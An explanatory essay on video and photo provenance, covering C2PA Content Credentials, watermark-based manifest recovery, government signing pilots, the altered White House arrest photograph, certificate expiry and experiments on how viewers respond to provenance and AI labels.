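WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people document abuses on video, has worried about that opposite error for some time. *Tomorrow’s Great Digital Divide* (2025), published by WITNESS, describes a possible future in which people trust one journalist's picture and reject another's because the second journalist had no access to signing tools. Courts might dismiss evidence of human rights violations because it lacks cryptographic metadata. If platforms required information that could identify the person filming, someone recording the police might have to choose between having the video seen and staying safe.

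Gregory, who works at WITNESS, recalls that about fifteen years ago people kept dismissing real footage from Syria and elsewhere as false. He and his colleagues worked with the Guardian Project, a group of developers, to build capture tools that would help people who filmed such footage answer the denials. Those tools are now called ProofMode. WITNESS wants signatures to protect true footage from denial, but it also fears that they will make unsigned true footage easier to deny. Both can happen, since signatures can help an activist with the app defend a video while making unsigned footage from a bystander's cheap phone easier to dismiss.

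Wider adoption will help only some of these people. Footage from before the standard will never have a record from the moment of filming, and some people have good reason not to use a tool that might expose them. WITNESS asks that provenance records include how a video was made but not who made it. It also argues that people shouldn't automatically dismiss a video because it lacks a record, or trust one because it has a record.

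Young and colleagues, in the Microsoft study, expect viewers to grow more sceptical of unsigned media as signed media becomes common. They suggest that checking tools might then need to show that provenance "cannot be asserted", and they mention citizens' film of atrocities as a case where viewers may have to rely on other evidence. They also want signing that works where internet access is intermittent. For now, almost every video online is unlabelled, so a careful viewer should judge an unlabelled video of a beating by the place, the witnesses and any other footage.

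### Finding a lost manifest through a watermark

A watermark, the hidden identifier that the IBC project tested, can lead back to a lost manifest if the signer prepares for it. The identifier is a number, and the procedure goes like this:

1. The signing software adds the watermark by slightly changing the pictures. It has to do this before computing the hash, because the watermark changes the hash.
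2. It signs the manifest, attaches it to the file and stores a copy in a database, filed under the watermark's number.
3. Later, a validator that finds no manifest in the file reads the number from the pictures and fetches the stored copy.
4. The validator computes the hash of the video it has and compares it with the hash in the stored manifest.

One simple way to hide a number shows why nobody sees it and why it can survive rough treatment. The software assigns *n* pixels to each bit of the number and secretly marks half of them "plus" and half "minus". To write a 1, it makes each plus pixel one brightness level lighter, out of 256, and each minus pixel one level darker. To write a 0, it does the reverse. To read the bit, a program adds up the plus pixels and subtracts the minus ones. The watermark shifts this total by *n*, up or down. The picture itself contributes a random amount of around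 σ√*n*, where σ measures how much brightness varies from pixel to pixel, so the watermark stands out by a factor of

*n* / (σ√*n*) = √*n* / σ.

With 10,000 pixels and a σ of 20, the factor is 5, and the program would misread the bit less than once in a million tries. A full high-definition frame has about two million pixels, enough for some 200 bits. Compression disturbs individual pixels but has much less effect on the total. Working systems are more complex and must also handle cropping and resizing, but they rely on the same repetition.

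The watermark leads to a manifest, but it doesn't prove that the manifest belongs to the video. Someone who has worked out the method could copy the watermark from a genuine news clip into a fake, and it would then lead to the genuine clip's manifest. The fourth step catches this, because the fake's hash doesn't match. C2PA advises designers to tell users when a record was recovered through a watermark.

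#### Sixty combinations

Young and colleagues considered what a checking tool should conclude when the signals disagree. They imagined a file that an AI service had created and signed online, in a secure data centre. The service protected the file with an attached manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint computed from the picture's appearance. Databases linked the watermark and the fingerprint to a stored copy of the manifest.

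The check on the attached manifest has three possible results: the manifest is present with a matching hash, present with a hash that doesn't match, or missing. The other two checks have five each, since the tool may fail to read the signal, fail to reach the database, or find that the stored manifest is gone. That gives 75 combinations in theory. The study lists 60 that known attacks and errors could produce, without claiming that the list is complete, and 20 of them give high confidence. They divide as follows by the state of the attached manifest.

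| Attached manifest | Combinations | High confidence | Low confidence | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present, hash matches | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Present, hash doesn't match | 22 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| Missing | 22 | 2 | 14 | 6 |

A file can reach high confidence by two routes. In 16 cases, the attached manifest validates and its hash matches the file. The watermark and fingerprint then make no difference, even if they are unreadable. In the other four, the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. Two of these four are files that have lost their manifest. In the other two, an attacker has probably attached the wrong manifest, and the watermark leads back to the right one. A fingerprint match never gives high confidence without one of these two routes, because different pictures can share a fingerprint.

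The table counts kinds of result, not how often they occur, so it doesn't follow that a third of videos would be verified. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable signal until the standard spreads. "High confidence" here means only that the file is the one the signer signed and that the signer's assertions are unchanged. Microsoft could vouch for the accuracy of those assertions only if it had generated and signed the media itself, online.

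Both routes require an exact hash match, which limits the watermark's usefulness on social media. The watermark can restore full confidence if a platform deletes the manifest but leaves the rest of the file alone. However, video platforms also routinely compress videos, so the hash no longer matches. Even if the watermark still leads to the right manifest, the result then falls into the low-confidence group. Young and colleagues advise validators to consider showing the public only high-confidence results and leaving the rest to forensic investigators. If validators did this, many genuine videos with a readable watermark would still appear without a record.

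The 60 combinations assume a signer in a secure data centre. Young and colleagues find that an ordinary offline camera can't support high confidence, because its owner may control the software that writes the manifest. They call for secure hardware in the device, like that in Google's Pixel 10. YouTube's "captured with a camera" label doesn't distinguish a phone with that hardware from a device with weaker protection. The "Info from" line names the signer, but this helps only viewers who know what that signer's products can do.

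### A real photograph made to look synthetic

False videos can pass as true, and Young and colleagues also describe how an attacker can discredit a real photograph using only accurate statements.

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of soldiers firing on a crowd, and the picture is 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high. An attacker opens a copy in an AI editing tool and erases a crisp packet from the pavement. The erased patch is 40 pixels by 40, or about 0.013% of the picture. The tool adds a valid signature and accurately records that someone used AI to modify part of the image, so the attacker doesn't have to forge anything. If the attacker then posts the copy on a site that reads the record and displays only "AI-modified", viewers have an apparent reason to dismiss the shooting.

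Their remedy is the display they recommend for edits in general, which shows a thumbnail of the source and marks the edited region. A viewer can then see that AI changed a small patch of pavement, and that the soldiers and the crowd were already there when the picture entered the editing tool. C2PA's standard can record such regions, and for a video it can also mark the affected frames. Its display advice discourages the words "AI-edited" or "AI-enhanced" unless the display gives checkable context about how AI affected the content. Google Photos uses the phrase "Edited with AI tools", which would apply equally to the crisp packet edit and to the addition of a gun.

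YouTube carries over an AI disclosure from a Content Credential only if the whole video is synthetic, so erasing the crisp packet from a video wouldn't trigger one that way, though the automatic detection introduced in 2026 might. The edited copy would have no camera label, like most videos. A missing camera label is less damaging than a misleading "AI" label, which is an argument for YouTube's narrow rule.

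A marked region shows where an edit is, but the viewer has to look at what it contains to judge how much the edit matters. An edit forty pixels square can make a distant person appear to hold a pistol, so a tool that hid small edits or called them minor would soon attract forgers. The thumbnail shows only the picture that went into the editing tool. If that picture had no manifest of its own, an earlier tool could have generated the whole scene.

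The best answer to the attack is therefore a signed original. If the photographer's camera signed the picture when she took it, she can publish that file, and anyone can compare it with the attacker's copy and see the crisp packet. Young and colleagues suggest that shared databases of manifests could one day let a checking tool find such originals automatically. But a bystander who filmed the soldiers on an old phone has only an unsigned file to counter the attacker's signed one.

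## Governments that sign their own videos and pictures

A government can sign everything it publishes, unlike a bystander with an old phone, who may be unable to sign a video. It has good reason to, because a forged official announcement can do harm within hours. Michael Moore, who heads information security for the Arizona Secretary of State, helps officials prepare for deepfakes meant to disrupt the state's elections, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2025). In January 2025 the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts published joint guidance on Content Credentials, including ways to keep the records from getting lost.

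### The UK trial

On 6 October 2026 Government Communications, part of the UK's Cabinet Office, published *Content Credentials: how we're helping you spot trusted government content*. It announced a trial in which the government would attach credentials to "some of our digital content" and test them over the following few weeks. The announcement doesn't specify which departments are taking part or whether the trial includes video. As of early December, the government does not appear to have published any results.

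Readers can check a file with free tools such as Adobe's Inspect. According to the announcement, these tools instantly show who created the content, whether someone edited it or used AI to generate it, and whether it came from an official government channel. Each of these checks has limitations in practice.

Many people see government pictures on social media, where platforms often remove the manifest. Someone who saves a suspicious picture from a platform and loads it into Inspect may find no credential, whether the government made the picture or a forger did. They could look for the same picture on a government website, but the website already shows who published it.

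Even if the credential survives, readers need to know which signer to expect, and the announcement doesn't name one. C2PA's trust list covers products, so Inspect might show the name of an editing program that a forger could also use. Adding the exact name to the announcement would make the check much more useful.

Inspect can show editing or AI use only if the signer or the signer's software recorded it. Inspect also accepted Horshack's Nikon picture as valid months after Nikon had revoked the certificate.

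### "Changed in a misleading way"

According to the announcement, people can use Content Credentials to confirm that an item is the government's own and "has not been changed in a misleading way". But a validator cannot test whether a change is misleading. It rejects any change to the hashed data after signing, even harmless compression, and accepts whatever the government did to the content before signing.

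Suppose a health department publishes a video about hospital waiting lists, which have fallen from 7.6 million people to 7.4 million, a drop of less than 3%. The video's bar chart starts at 7.3 million instead of zero, so the second bar is only a third as tall as the first. The department signs the finished video. Every number in it is correct and the signature is valid, but a viewer who glances at the bars will think that the lists have collapsed. (The figures are invented.)

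The announcement was probably meant to say that no outsider had doctored the content. It was about deepfakes, and read that way, its promise is nearly right. But the wording also covers changes by the government itself, which then judges whether its own editing misleads. The statement "This file has not changed since the Cabinet Office signed it" would be less reassuring, but a validator could check it.

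### Rejecting a forged announcement

Official signing is most useful against impostors. Suppose that, the day before an election, a fake video shows Arizona's Secretary of State saying that voting in one county has moved to Wednesday. The forger can copy the seal, the face and the voice, but not the signature, as with a counterfeit BBC report. The office can publish a signed correction, and because the forger may fake a correction too, it helps that newsrooms can confirm within seconds that the office's is real.

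As with the BBC's clips, the forged video's missing signature is weak evidence of forgery unless nearly all genuine videos have one. A government that signs only "some" of its content can't offer that assurance.

A government could start with a narrow promise, such as signing every video about when and where to vote. Such videos are few, and one office controls them. If a local radio station received an unsigned one that appeared to come directly from that office, it would have good reason to call the office before broadcasting it. The promise would help less with a copy forwarded through a messaging app, since the app might have removed the signature.

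### The White House's altered arrest photograph

On 22 January 2026 the White House posted a picture on X that showed Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, in tears after her arrest. The arrest followed a protest against immigration enforcement that disrupted a church service in St Paul, Minnesota. In the original photograph, her expression is neutral.

According to an Associated Press fact-check, published in The Journal as *White House shares altered image showing arrest of civil rights attorney*, Attorney General Pam Bondi announced Levy Armstrong's arrest at 9:28 a.m. US Eastern time, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted the original photograph at 10:21, and the White House posted the version with tears at 10:54. The badge on the person behind Levy Armstrong and the lights through a curtain are in the same positions in both pictures, so the two weren't taken moments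 apart. Her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, who was present, said she had been calm. Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest the next day, Fortune (2026) reported.

The White House did not disclose the alteration when it posted the picture, according to Khaleej Times' *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026). Its deputy communications director, Kaelan Dorr, later answered critics with a post that included "The memes will continue". The administration had often shared AI-generated images before, many of them cartoonlike, but Fortune noted that this one was realistic.

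It is less certain which tool made the tears. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) describes tests with SynthID, Google's system for finding hidden watermarks from its AI tools. The first test indicated that someone had altered the picture with Google's AI, but a later one indicated that the picture was authentic. Google said it was trying to understand the discrepancy. Anyone can confirm without SynthID that somebody altered the picture by comparing it with the original.

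#### If the White House had signed it

If the White House had signed the altered picture just before posting it, a validator would have found the file unchanged since signing, and a viewer could have correctly concluded that it came from the White House. Going by the UK announcement's wording, the viewer could also have concluded that nobody had changed the picture in a misleading way. That would have been wrong, because the misleading change was made before the signing.

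A detailed manifest could have exposed the alteration by listing the original photograph as an ingredient and marking the face as edited. But the publisher decides how much of this to include. In its older guidance for developers, C2PA accepts that a publisher may want to remove all information about how an image was captured and edited, and leave only the publisher's own publishing information. IPTC recommends that newsrooms do much the same to protect witnesses. A government could use the same procedure to remove the record that tears were added.

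A signature on the original would have been more useful. If the photographer's camera had signed the picture, or Homeland Security had signed and time-stamped it before Noem's post, anyone could have shown that the version with the neutral expression existed before 10:54. The original was already public, and reporters needed only to look at the badge and the lights. A signed original would have mattered more if the altered version had come out first and the government had called the original fake.

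### Making denial harder

Signing is also useful when the signer is dishonest. C2PA lists "non-repudiation" among the principles of its security model, which generally means that signers cannot credibly deny having signed something. A government that signs a misleading picture gives its critics lasting proof of where the picture came from.

Such proof was hardly necessary for the arrest photograph, because it appeared on an official account, The Intercept found no earlier copy with image search tools, and Dorr defended the post. But officials sometimes delete posts, leaving only screenshots, which anyone can fake. A reporter who had saved the signed file could still show which key had signed it. The government could reply that someone had stolen the key, but it would then have to explain the theft and why it had not revoked the certificate.

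The same proof could be useful in court. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence lawyer, told The Intercept that in such a case he would try to use the altered photograph as evidence of a political prosecution. Another lawyer, Ron Kuby, doubted that it would lead a judge to dismiss the charges. To use such a picture after the post had disappeared, a lawyer would first have to prove who published it.

This works only if the signed record names the government and not just the signing software. Even a certificate in the White House's name wouldn't identify the employee who added the tears.

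A publisher can also avoid accountability by leaving an embarrassing picture unsigned, so voluntary signing mostly covers material the publisher is willing to take responsibility for. If a government had to sign everything on its official accounts, an unsigned picture there would at least break a rule, and somebody would have to explain the omission.

### Arizona's photographs a year later

Accountability and protection against forgery both require a signature that people can still check when a dispute arises, perhaps years later. Arizona's pilot shows how that check can fail even without an attacker.

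On 13 January 2025 Adrian Fontes, Arizona's Secretary of State, announced that his office would put Content Credentials on its images. He worked with Microsoft and Truepic, and the first signed pictures showed the opening day of the state legislature. In Truepic's copy of the press release, *Fontes Promotes a Transparent Digital Environment on Opening Day* (2025), Fontes compares the credentials to "a blue checkmark for photos and videos". According to the release, the pilot won't eradicate deception, but voters who see valid credentials on the office's media "can be assured that the content they are consuming is authentic".

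A picture from the pilot passed validation in January 2025. When Golaszewski and colleagues checked it a year later, it failed in both Adobe's Inspect and the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify tool, although the file had not changed. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates.

#### Why an old signature stops working

Certificates expire to limit how long a stolen or forgotten key remains useful, and to make the issuer check the holder again. Suppose a certificate is valid from time *a* to time *b*. If the picture has no trusted time-stamp, the validator knows only the time *v* at which it is doing the check, so it requires

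*a* ≤ *v* ≤ *b*.

Every picture fails this test eventually, because *v* keeps moving forward. If an outside authority has certified that the signature existed at time *t*, the validator can instead require

*a* ≤ *t* ≤ *b*.

Here *t* is fixed, so a picture that passes once will not fail later merely because the signer's certificate has expired.

Suppose a hypothetical certificate is valid from 1 July 2024 to 30 June 2025, and a picture is signed with it on 13 January 2025. The picture passes validation in February 2025, but it fails in January 2026 unless it has a time-stamp from the day of signing. The validator can't use a date that the signer wrote in the manifest instead, because someone who obtained the key in 2026 could write "January 2025" on a new forgery.

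A signer who was offline or forgot can add a time-stamp later, but C2PA notes that this must happen before the certificate expires. A time-stamp from August 2025 would show only that the signature existed by August, when the certificate in the example had already expired. The signer might have made it in January or the day before the time-stamp.

C2PA's security notes state that manifests can be validated indefinitely, even after the signing certificate expires. According to version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, this requires the signature to have a trusted time-stamp. The Arizona picture probably had no time-stamp, or had one that the two tools did not accept. The picture failed at about the time C2PA froze its interim trust list, but the freeze alone should not have caused this. The list still covers content signed before a certificate expired, provided a validator can establish the signing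 date.

Expired certificates also appear on news sites. In July 2026 IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, an ongoing survey, found manifests in only 15 of 6,845 images. Thirteen were valid, one image had changed after signing, and one had an expired certificate. IPTC reports the last two separately, but other tools may not. C2PA advises validators not to show consumers a manifest's data if any part of it fails validation, so a voter might see no difference between an official photograph with an expired certificate and a doctored one.

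#### Election records

US law requires election officers to keep certain records for 22 months after a federal election, according to GovInfo's *Federal Election Records*. The U.S. Department of Justice says the rule covers records relating to any "act requisite to voting", including digital ones. Officials must keep those records from the 3 November 2026 election until September 2028. A one-year certificate issued just before that election would expire about ten months before the retention period ends.

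Golaszewski and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they call expiring credentials incompatible with this rule and with a two-year rule for political advertisements. The election law requires officials to preserve records, which they can do whether or not a signature still validates. A photograph of a legislature's opening day is also hardly a record of an act requisite to voting. Expiry becomes a serious problem if an office relies on the signature to prove that a record is genuine. Such an office should time-stamp each file when signing it and test the archive early enough to add any missing time-stamps.

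Expiry can also help a government deny that it published something. If the White House had signed the altered arrest photograph with a one-year certificate and no time-stamp, it could respond to a signed copy in 2028 by suggesting that someone had obtained an old key and made the picture later.

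## What viewers believe when they see a provenance label

Arizona's picture failed validation although nobody had changed it, and a voter who saw the failure would have had to guess what it meant. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) ran an online experiment with 595 people in the US and UK to test how they reacted to provenance labels, including labels that report a failure. Two of the five authors worked at Adobe and one at the BBC, and C2PA paid for the research. Their less flattering results are more convincing because they had reason to hope the labels would work.

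### A mock feed, before and after provenance

Each participant saw an imitation Twitter feed of nine posts, seven with images and two with videos. Six of the nine came from the archives of Snopes, a fact-checking site, so the researchers knew the story behind them. The other three were news articles.

Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the image or video in each post to give reliable information, and how much they agreed with a claim about it. They then rated the same posts again, this time with an icon that opened a panel naming the signers and describing the edits.

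To find out whether people had moved towards the truth, Feng and colleagues calculated a "correction". If *a* is a participant's first rating of a claim, *b* the second, and *T* the right answer, then

correction = |*a* − *T*| − |*b* − *T*|.

Someone had combined separate footage to make a video that seemed to show a dog narrowly escaping from an alligator pit, so the correct rating for the claim that it was real was 1. A participant whose rating went from 4 to 2 would have a correction of |4 − 1| − |2 − 1| = 2, which counts as progress. For a photograph whose claim was true, the correct rating is 5, so the same change gives |4 − 5| − |2 − 5| = −2, which counts as harm.

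Belief in the dog video fell by an average of 0.92 points, from 3.09 to about 2.2. The other composite was a picture, and average belief in it fell by 0.82 points. Americans saw Eric Trump holding a shovel backwards, while the British saw a dog defecating on the steps of 10 Downing Street. The panel for a composite showed the original material, so participants could see what the forger had combined.

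These are good results for the kind of deception that a provenance record can expose. They probably overstate the effect on a real platform, because the researchers had shown participants how to open the panel, and a couple of them said they would otherwise have missed the icon. The study also had no group that rated the posts twice without provenance, so a second look may explain part of the change.

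### An honest photograph marked "invalid"

About half the participants saw a feed in which some records had problems. A record marked "incomplete" had missed an edit, usually because the editing tool didn't support the standard. "Invalid" meant somebody had tampered with the record. The researchers did not explain the labels, since platforms often introduce them without explanation. In these feeds, belief in the claims changed as follows:

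| Mark on the record | Change in belief, true claims | Change in belief, false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.45 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.24 | −0.57 |

The largest change in the table is a shift in the wrong direction on a single item, a genuine news photograph of trucks on an empty street in Myanmar. Trust in the photograph fell by 1.14 points. Average belief in the correct claim about it fell from about 3.8 to 2.6, which means participants went from leaning towards believing the claim to leaning towards disbelieving it.

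The "invalid" mark caused nearly all of this drop in belief. Belief fell 1.16 points more among participants who saw the photograph marked "invalid" than among those who saw it with a normal record. Participants were randomly assigned to these groups, so seeing the photograph a second time can't explain the difference.

Feng and colleagues accept that an invalid record may justify some suspicion, because someone may have tampered with it on purpose. But a validator can't tell malicious tampering from harmless compression. For the false video in the table, the "invalid" mark reduced belief by 0.54 points compared with a normal record. If these two items were typical, and a point of belief mattered equally in both cases, the warning would do more good than harm only when at least

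1.16 / (1.16 + 0.54) ≈ 68%

of the items bearing it were misleading. Two items can't establish a reliable threshold. Still, with platforms compressing nearly everything and certificates expiring, it seems unlikely that two-thirds of failed records would belong to misleading videos. That favours C2PA's advice to hide a failed record from the public over displaying it with a warning.

The word "incomplete", which C2PA's design advice suggests for a lightly retouched picture, also reduced belief. Belief in a news article marked "incomplete" fell 0.43 points more than belief in the same article with a normal record. One participant wanted the phrase changed to something "more condemning", such as "unreliable source". At least some viewers, then, take an incomplete record as a reason to distrust the picture.

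Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the credibility of a provenance record with the credibility of the content. Several participants asked for traffic-light colours to show what they could trust, and one took the name "Adobe" to mean that somebody had manipulated the image. Yet participants rated their understanding of the display at 4.11 out of 5, so asking people whether they understand a label is a poor test of whether they do.

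### Genuine pictures with false captions

Each feed also had two undoctored items with false claims attached, much like the fuel depot clip captioned "Tehran tonight". One was a photograph of a meteor that seemed to be falling into a volcano. The other was a video that differed by country, and British participants saw one with the claim that CNN had staged a protest by Muslims after the 2017 London attack. Feng and colleagues don't discuss these two items together as a test of false captions, but their averages give some idea of what happened.

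The figure for false claims with an invalid record comes from this video alone. Belief fell by 0.57 points, of which 0.54 came from the mark, so a normal record would have changed belief by only about 0.03 points. The mark made people's beliefs more accurate, but for a reason unrelated to what was wrong with the claim.

The researchers averaged the meteor photograph with a correctly described photograph of a three-necked guitar. Let *x* be the change in belief in the false claim about the meteor and *y* the change in belief in the true claim about the guitar. Average belief in the pair rose by 0.21 points, and the average correction was zero:

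(*x* + *y*) / 2 = 0.21 and (*y* − *x*) / 2 = 0.

Both equations hold only if *x* and *y* are each 0.21. Participants' confidence in the false claim would then have risen as much as their confidence in the true one. This is only a hint, because some of the published averages don't fit the same arithmetic. For false claims with a normal record, the drop in belief and the correction should be equal, but belief fell by 0.25 points and the correction was only 0.16.

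A rise in belief would make sense, however, because the photograph was real and an accurate record would have confirmed that. The camera angle made it misleading. It took scientific calculations to show that the meteor had probably landed about 10 kilometres from the volcano, and participants could not have learned this from a list of signers and edits.

### More detail, more trust

*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which measured trust in the publisher among 6,114 people in the US, the UK and Norway. Each participant saw previews of six news stories, three from a highly trusted outlet and three from a less trusted one. In the UK, these were BBC News and *The Sun*. The stories were mostly neutral ones about finance and the economy, with still images.

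Under the image was either nothing or one of three labels. The shortest was a logo with the words "Content Credentials". The middle one added details such as the photographer, date and place, and the fullest also described the edits and how someone had verified the image. Compared with no label, average ratings on seven-point scales rose by these amounts:

| Label | Trust in the outlet | Credibility of its images | Clarity about the image and its origin |
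|---|---|---|---|
| Logo only | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Source details | 0.29 | 0.54 | 1.51 |
| Full details | 0.50 | 0.77 | 2.01 |

"Credibility" here combines ratings of how fair, accurate and unbiased the outlet's images were. The sample was large and the pattern clear, but the logo alone did not raise trust in the US. Age, sex and political views made no detectable difference to the labels' effect on trust.

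The experiment had no false stories, so it can't show whether labels help people tell true stories from false ones. Psychologists measure this ability with discernment, the gap between people's ratings of true and false items. Suppose that without labels people give true stories 4.5 out of 7 and false ones 3.5, a discernment of 1. If a label adds half a point to both, trust rises but discernment is still 1. Trattner and colleagues write that news organisations can use such labels to counter AI-generated disinformation, but they didn't show participants any disinformation.

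Some of the details on the labels weren't real. The researchers made up any detail they couldn't find in public sources and used the same placeholder text for the edits throughout, which was a reasonable way to keep the labels comparable. But participants trusted the outlets more even though they couldn't check the details, so a dishonest publisher who invented its details might gain just as much trust.

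It's also hard to say how much of the half-point gain comes from provenance. The fullest label included a statement that somebody had verified the picture, and a reader might sensibly give that more weight than a date or a photographer's name. Because the label added this statement and the edit description together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

Less trusted outlets gained slightly more, by about 0.05 points for each step up in detail. Over three steps that comes to roughly 0.16 points, while the gap in trust between the two kinds of outlet was about one point, so labels would do little to close it. But the result shows that an outlet doesn't need a good reputation to benefit from a label. Trattner and colleagues suggest that less trusted outlets have more room to improve.

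In Britain the survey began on 28 October 2024, the day *Panorama* broadcast its misleading edit of Trump's speech. The trust question was about information from the BBC in general, so a detailed label under a stock photograph could raise a participant's rating of the whole organisation. The label was unrelated to how the BBC had edited the speech.

### What the BBC learned from its own audiences

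The BBC's research began in 2021 and produced more modest results. In *Media Provenance*, Bevan, Earnshaw and colleagues describe a survey of 200 people and interviews with 15. They found that provenance information had a mainly neutral effect on trust, with some signs of an increase, but that it raised trust in BBC News content among people who don't use the BBC.

Two BBC researchers said at a research conference that trust among BBC users was already high and did not change, according to Research Live's *Trust in news media could be boosted by including image provenance*. Trattner and colleagues found the opposite tendency in ratings of images, where an outlet's regular users responded slightly more to labels than other people did. Both differences may be real, since the studies used different outlets and questions, but a publisher can't learn much from either about whom a label will persuade.

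Without provenance information, people in the BBC's tests trusted pictures from the public most, stock images less, and editorial images least. When they were given it, they trusted all three equally. Bevan and colleagues call this an "equaliser" of trust. Whether this is an improvement depends on how reliable the pictures were, which the tests did not measure.

The BBC then put Content Credentials on some BBC Verify stories. BBC News Labs' *Embedding transparency, enhancing trust* describes the trial as a way to find out whether audiences would value them. *Does provenance build trust?* (Monday and Strappelli, 2024) reports that, of 1,200 people who responded, 83% said they trusted the media more after seeing the credentials and 96% said they found them useful.

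These percentages suggest a much more positive response than a "mainly neutral" effect, but they come from a weaker method. Participants chose to take part, and people who like a new feature are more likely to answer questions about it. They answered three multiple-choice questions, and telling a broadcaster that you trust it more is different from rating its stories higher than a comparison group does. Monday and Strappelli describe the trial as limited and call for more representative ones.

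The BBC's credentials also described how BBC Verify's journalists had checked material from the public, as well as its provenance. The journalists compare locations and weather and search for earlier copies. A reader who trusted a video more after learning that a journalist had matched the buildings to a map was responding to evidence about its content. The signature showed that the description of the checks came from the BBC. This kind of label deserves more trust than a record of origin alone if the journalists did the checks well.

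### A letter grade for the record

In *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System*, Forstner, Lysova and colleagues (2025) tried to make provenance easier to read with an "Image Trust Score" that summarised the quality of an image's provenance data. They modelled it on the Nutri-Score, which grades food from A to E. They tested colour and black-and-white versions against a simplified C2PA label and no label, with 202 people in the UK and US. Participants chose news articles from a page of recommendations and then rated them.

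Participants found the letter grade more useful than the C2PA label for choosing an article, at about 4.4 against 3.8 on a seven-point scale. None of the labels significantly raised trust in the images, but all of them raised trust in the articles, even though they described only the images. Forstner and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which a good impression of the picture spreads to the text. The study had only about 50 people in each group, so it could also have missed a small effect on trust in the images.

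When the researchers asked what the label represented, 44% of participants wrongly chose "How trustworthy the article is". Participants could choose several answers, and the researchers counted "How trustworthy the image is" as correct. A provenance record can't show that either, so the researchers would probably have found more misunderstanding with stricter marking.

Only 2% to 6% of participants, depending on the label, clicked for an explanation. YouTube's camera label and most Content Credentials show their useful details only after a click, so perhaps hardly anyone sees them.

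A letter grade would make viewers more likely to mistake provenance for accuracy. A nutrition grade tells shoppers about the food itself, but a provenance grade describes only the record of a video's origin and edits. If the BBC had signed *Panorama* with a complete edit history, the programme could have earned an A, and many viewers would have taken this as a grade for the journalism. Participants saw only the top grade, so the study did not test how people would treat an accurate picture with a D.

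### How AI labels affect the pictures without them

A label may also change what people think of the posts around it. Feng and colleagues saw a small sign of this in feeds where some records were incomplete or invalid. Posts with a normal record gained about 0.09 points more belief in those feeds than in feeds where every record was normal.

Two experiments on AI labels examined such effects more directly. In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues, 2025), 1,354 people in the US and EU judged whether the claims in 24 social media posts were true. Half the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made images, with six true and six false claims in each half. One group saw no labels, a second saw every AI image labelled, and a third saw labels with some errors.

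The labels helped people reject false claims with AI images, the posts they were meant for. Participants who saw labels rejected these claims 84.9% of the time, compared with 82.1% for those who saw none. But they also became less willing to believe true claims with AI images, and more willing to believe false claims with genuine images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than participants who saw no labels.

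The third effect matters most for the "Tehran tonight" clip. The footage is genuine, so it would never carry an AI label, but AI labels on neighbouring posts could make its false caption more convincing. Höltervennhoff and colleagues offer two explanations. People may take the absence of a label as a sign that a claim is true, which is the "implied truth effect" that C2PA warns designers about. Or the labels may draw their attention to AI and make them forget older tricks such as cropping and false captions. The experiment doesn't establish which explanation is right. A clearer label might correct the first error but might do nothing about the second.

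Participants liked the labels all the same. Of those who had seen them, 76% wanted them on real platforms.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found a smaller effect among 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each saw 12 posts, half with AI-made or AI-altered images and half with news photographs of real events, and judged whether the event shown had happened. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images had labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered belief in the labelled image by about 0.09, and seeing labels raised belief in unlabelled images by 0.019.

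This increase was clearest for the authentic photographs, at 0.024. For unlabelled AI images it was 0.011, too small to distinguish from chance. Slightly more belief in authentic photographs of real events is a benefit, so on this evidence the side effect looks fairly harmless. But the experiment did not include genuine photographs with false captions, the posts on which Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels did harm.

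How much a platform labels also matters. Let *c* be the share of AI images that it labels. If each label lowers belief by 0.092 and the labels together raise belief in every unlabelled image by 0.019, average belief in AI images falls only when

0.092*c* > 0.019(1 − *c*),

which means that *c* must exceed about 17%. In Indicator's second audit, LinkedIn and Pinterest were well above this threshold, but Instagram, which labelled 14% of the images, fell short. With the smaller estimate of 0.011, the threshold drops to about 11% and Instagram passes. The side effect might also shrink when people see fewer labels, so these thresholds are rough. They do suggest that a platform which labels AI images only occasionally may get almost nothing for its trouble.

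Pawelczyk and colleagues propose testing a "Human-made" label alongside the AI label. They cite an experiment with news headlines in which adding "Verified" labels counteracted the implied truth effect. But "Verified" meant that someone had checked the facts. "Human-made", like YouTube's "Captured with a camera", would describe only how a picture was made, and the "Tehran tonight" clip would qualify for it. Such a label might protect people from unlabelled AI images while making genuine footage with a false caption more persuasive.

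### Wording, video and what these experiments leave out

Changing a label's wording has had little measured effect. Feng and colleagues compared "Content Credentials", "Content Attribution", "Content History" and "Content Provenance", and found no significant differences in belief, trust or understanding. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that "AI-generated" and "Misleading" lowered belief by almost exactly the same amount, although the first describes how an image was made and the second warns about its effect. People may have treated both labels as a general signal to be careful.

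Stronger wording may affect belief more. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite an American study in which the label "Manipulated" lowered belief about twice as much as "AI-generated". But all of these labels either name the provenance record or raise doubt about the picture. None of the experiments described here tested a reassuring phrase like "Captured with a camera", which viewers might more easily mistake for a guarantee.

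There is little evidence about video. Only two of the nine posts that each participant saw in the 2023 experiment were videos, and the later experiments used still images. Feng and colleagues mention an earlier study of provenance indicators for video, but it measured whether people could interpret the indicators, not whether they believed the videos. People watching a video have less time to read a panel, and an edit can mislead through what it leaves out, as *Panorama*'s did. Moruzzi (2025) reports on a workshop with 34 expert users from across the creative industries and describes this area, including the audiences who eventually see the content, as under-researched.

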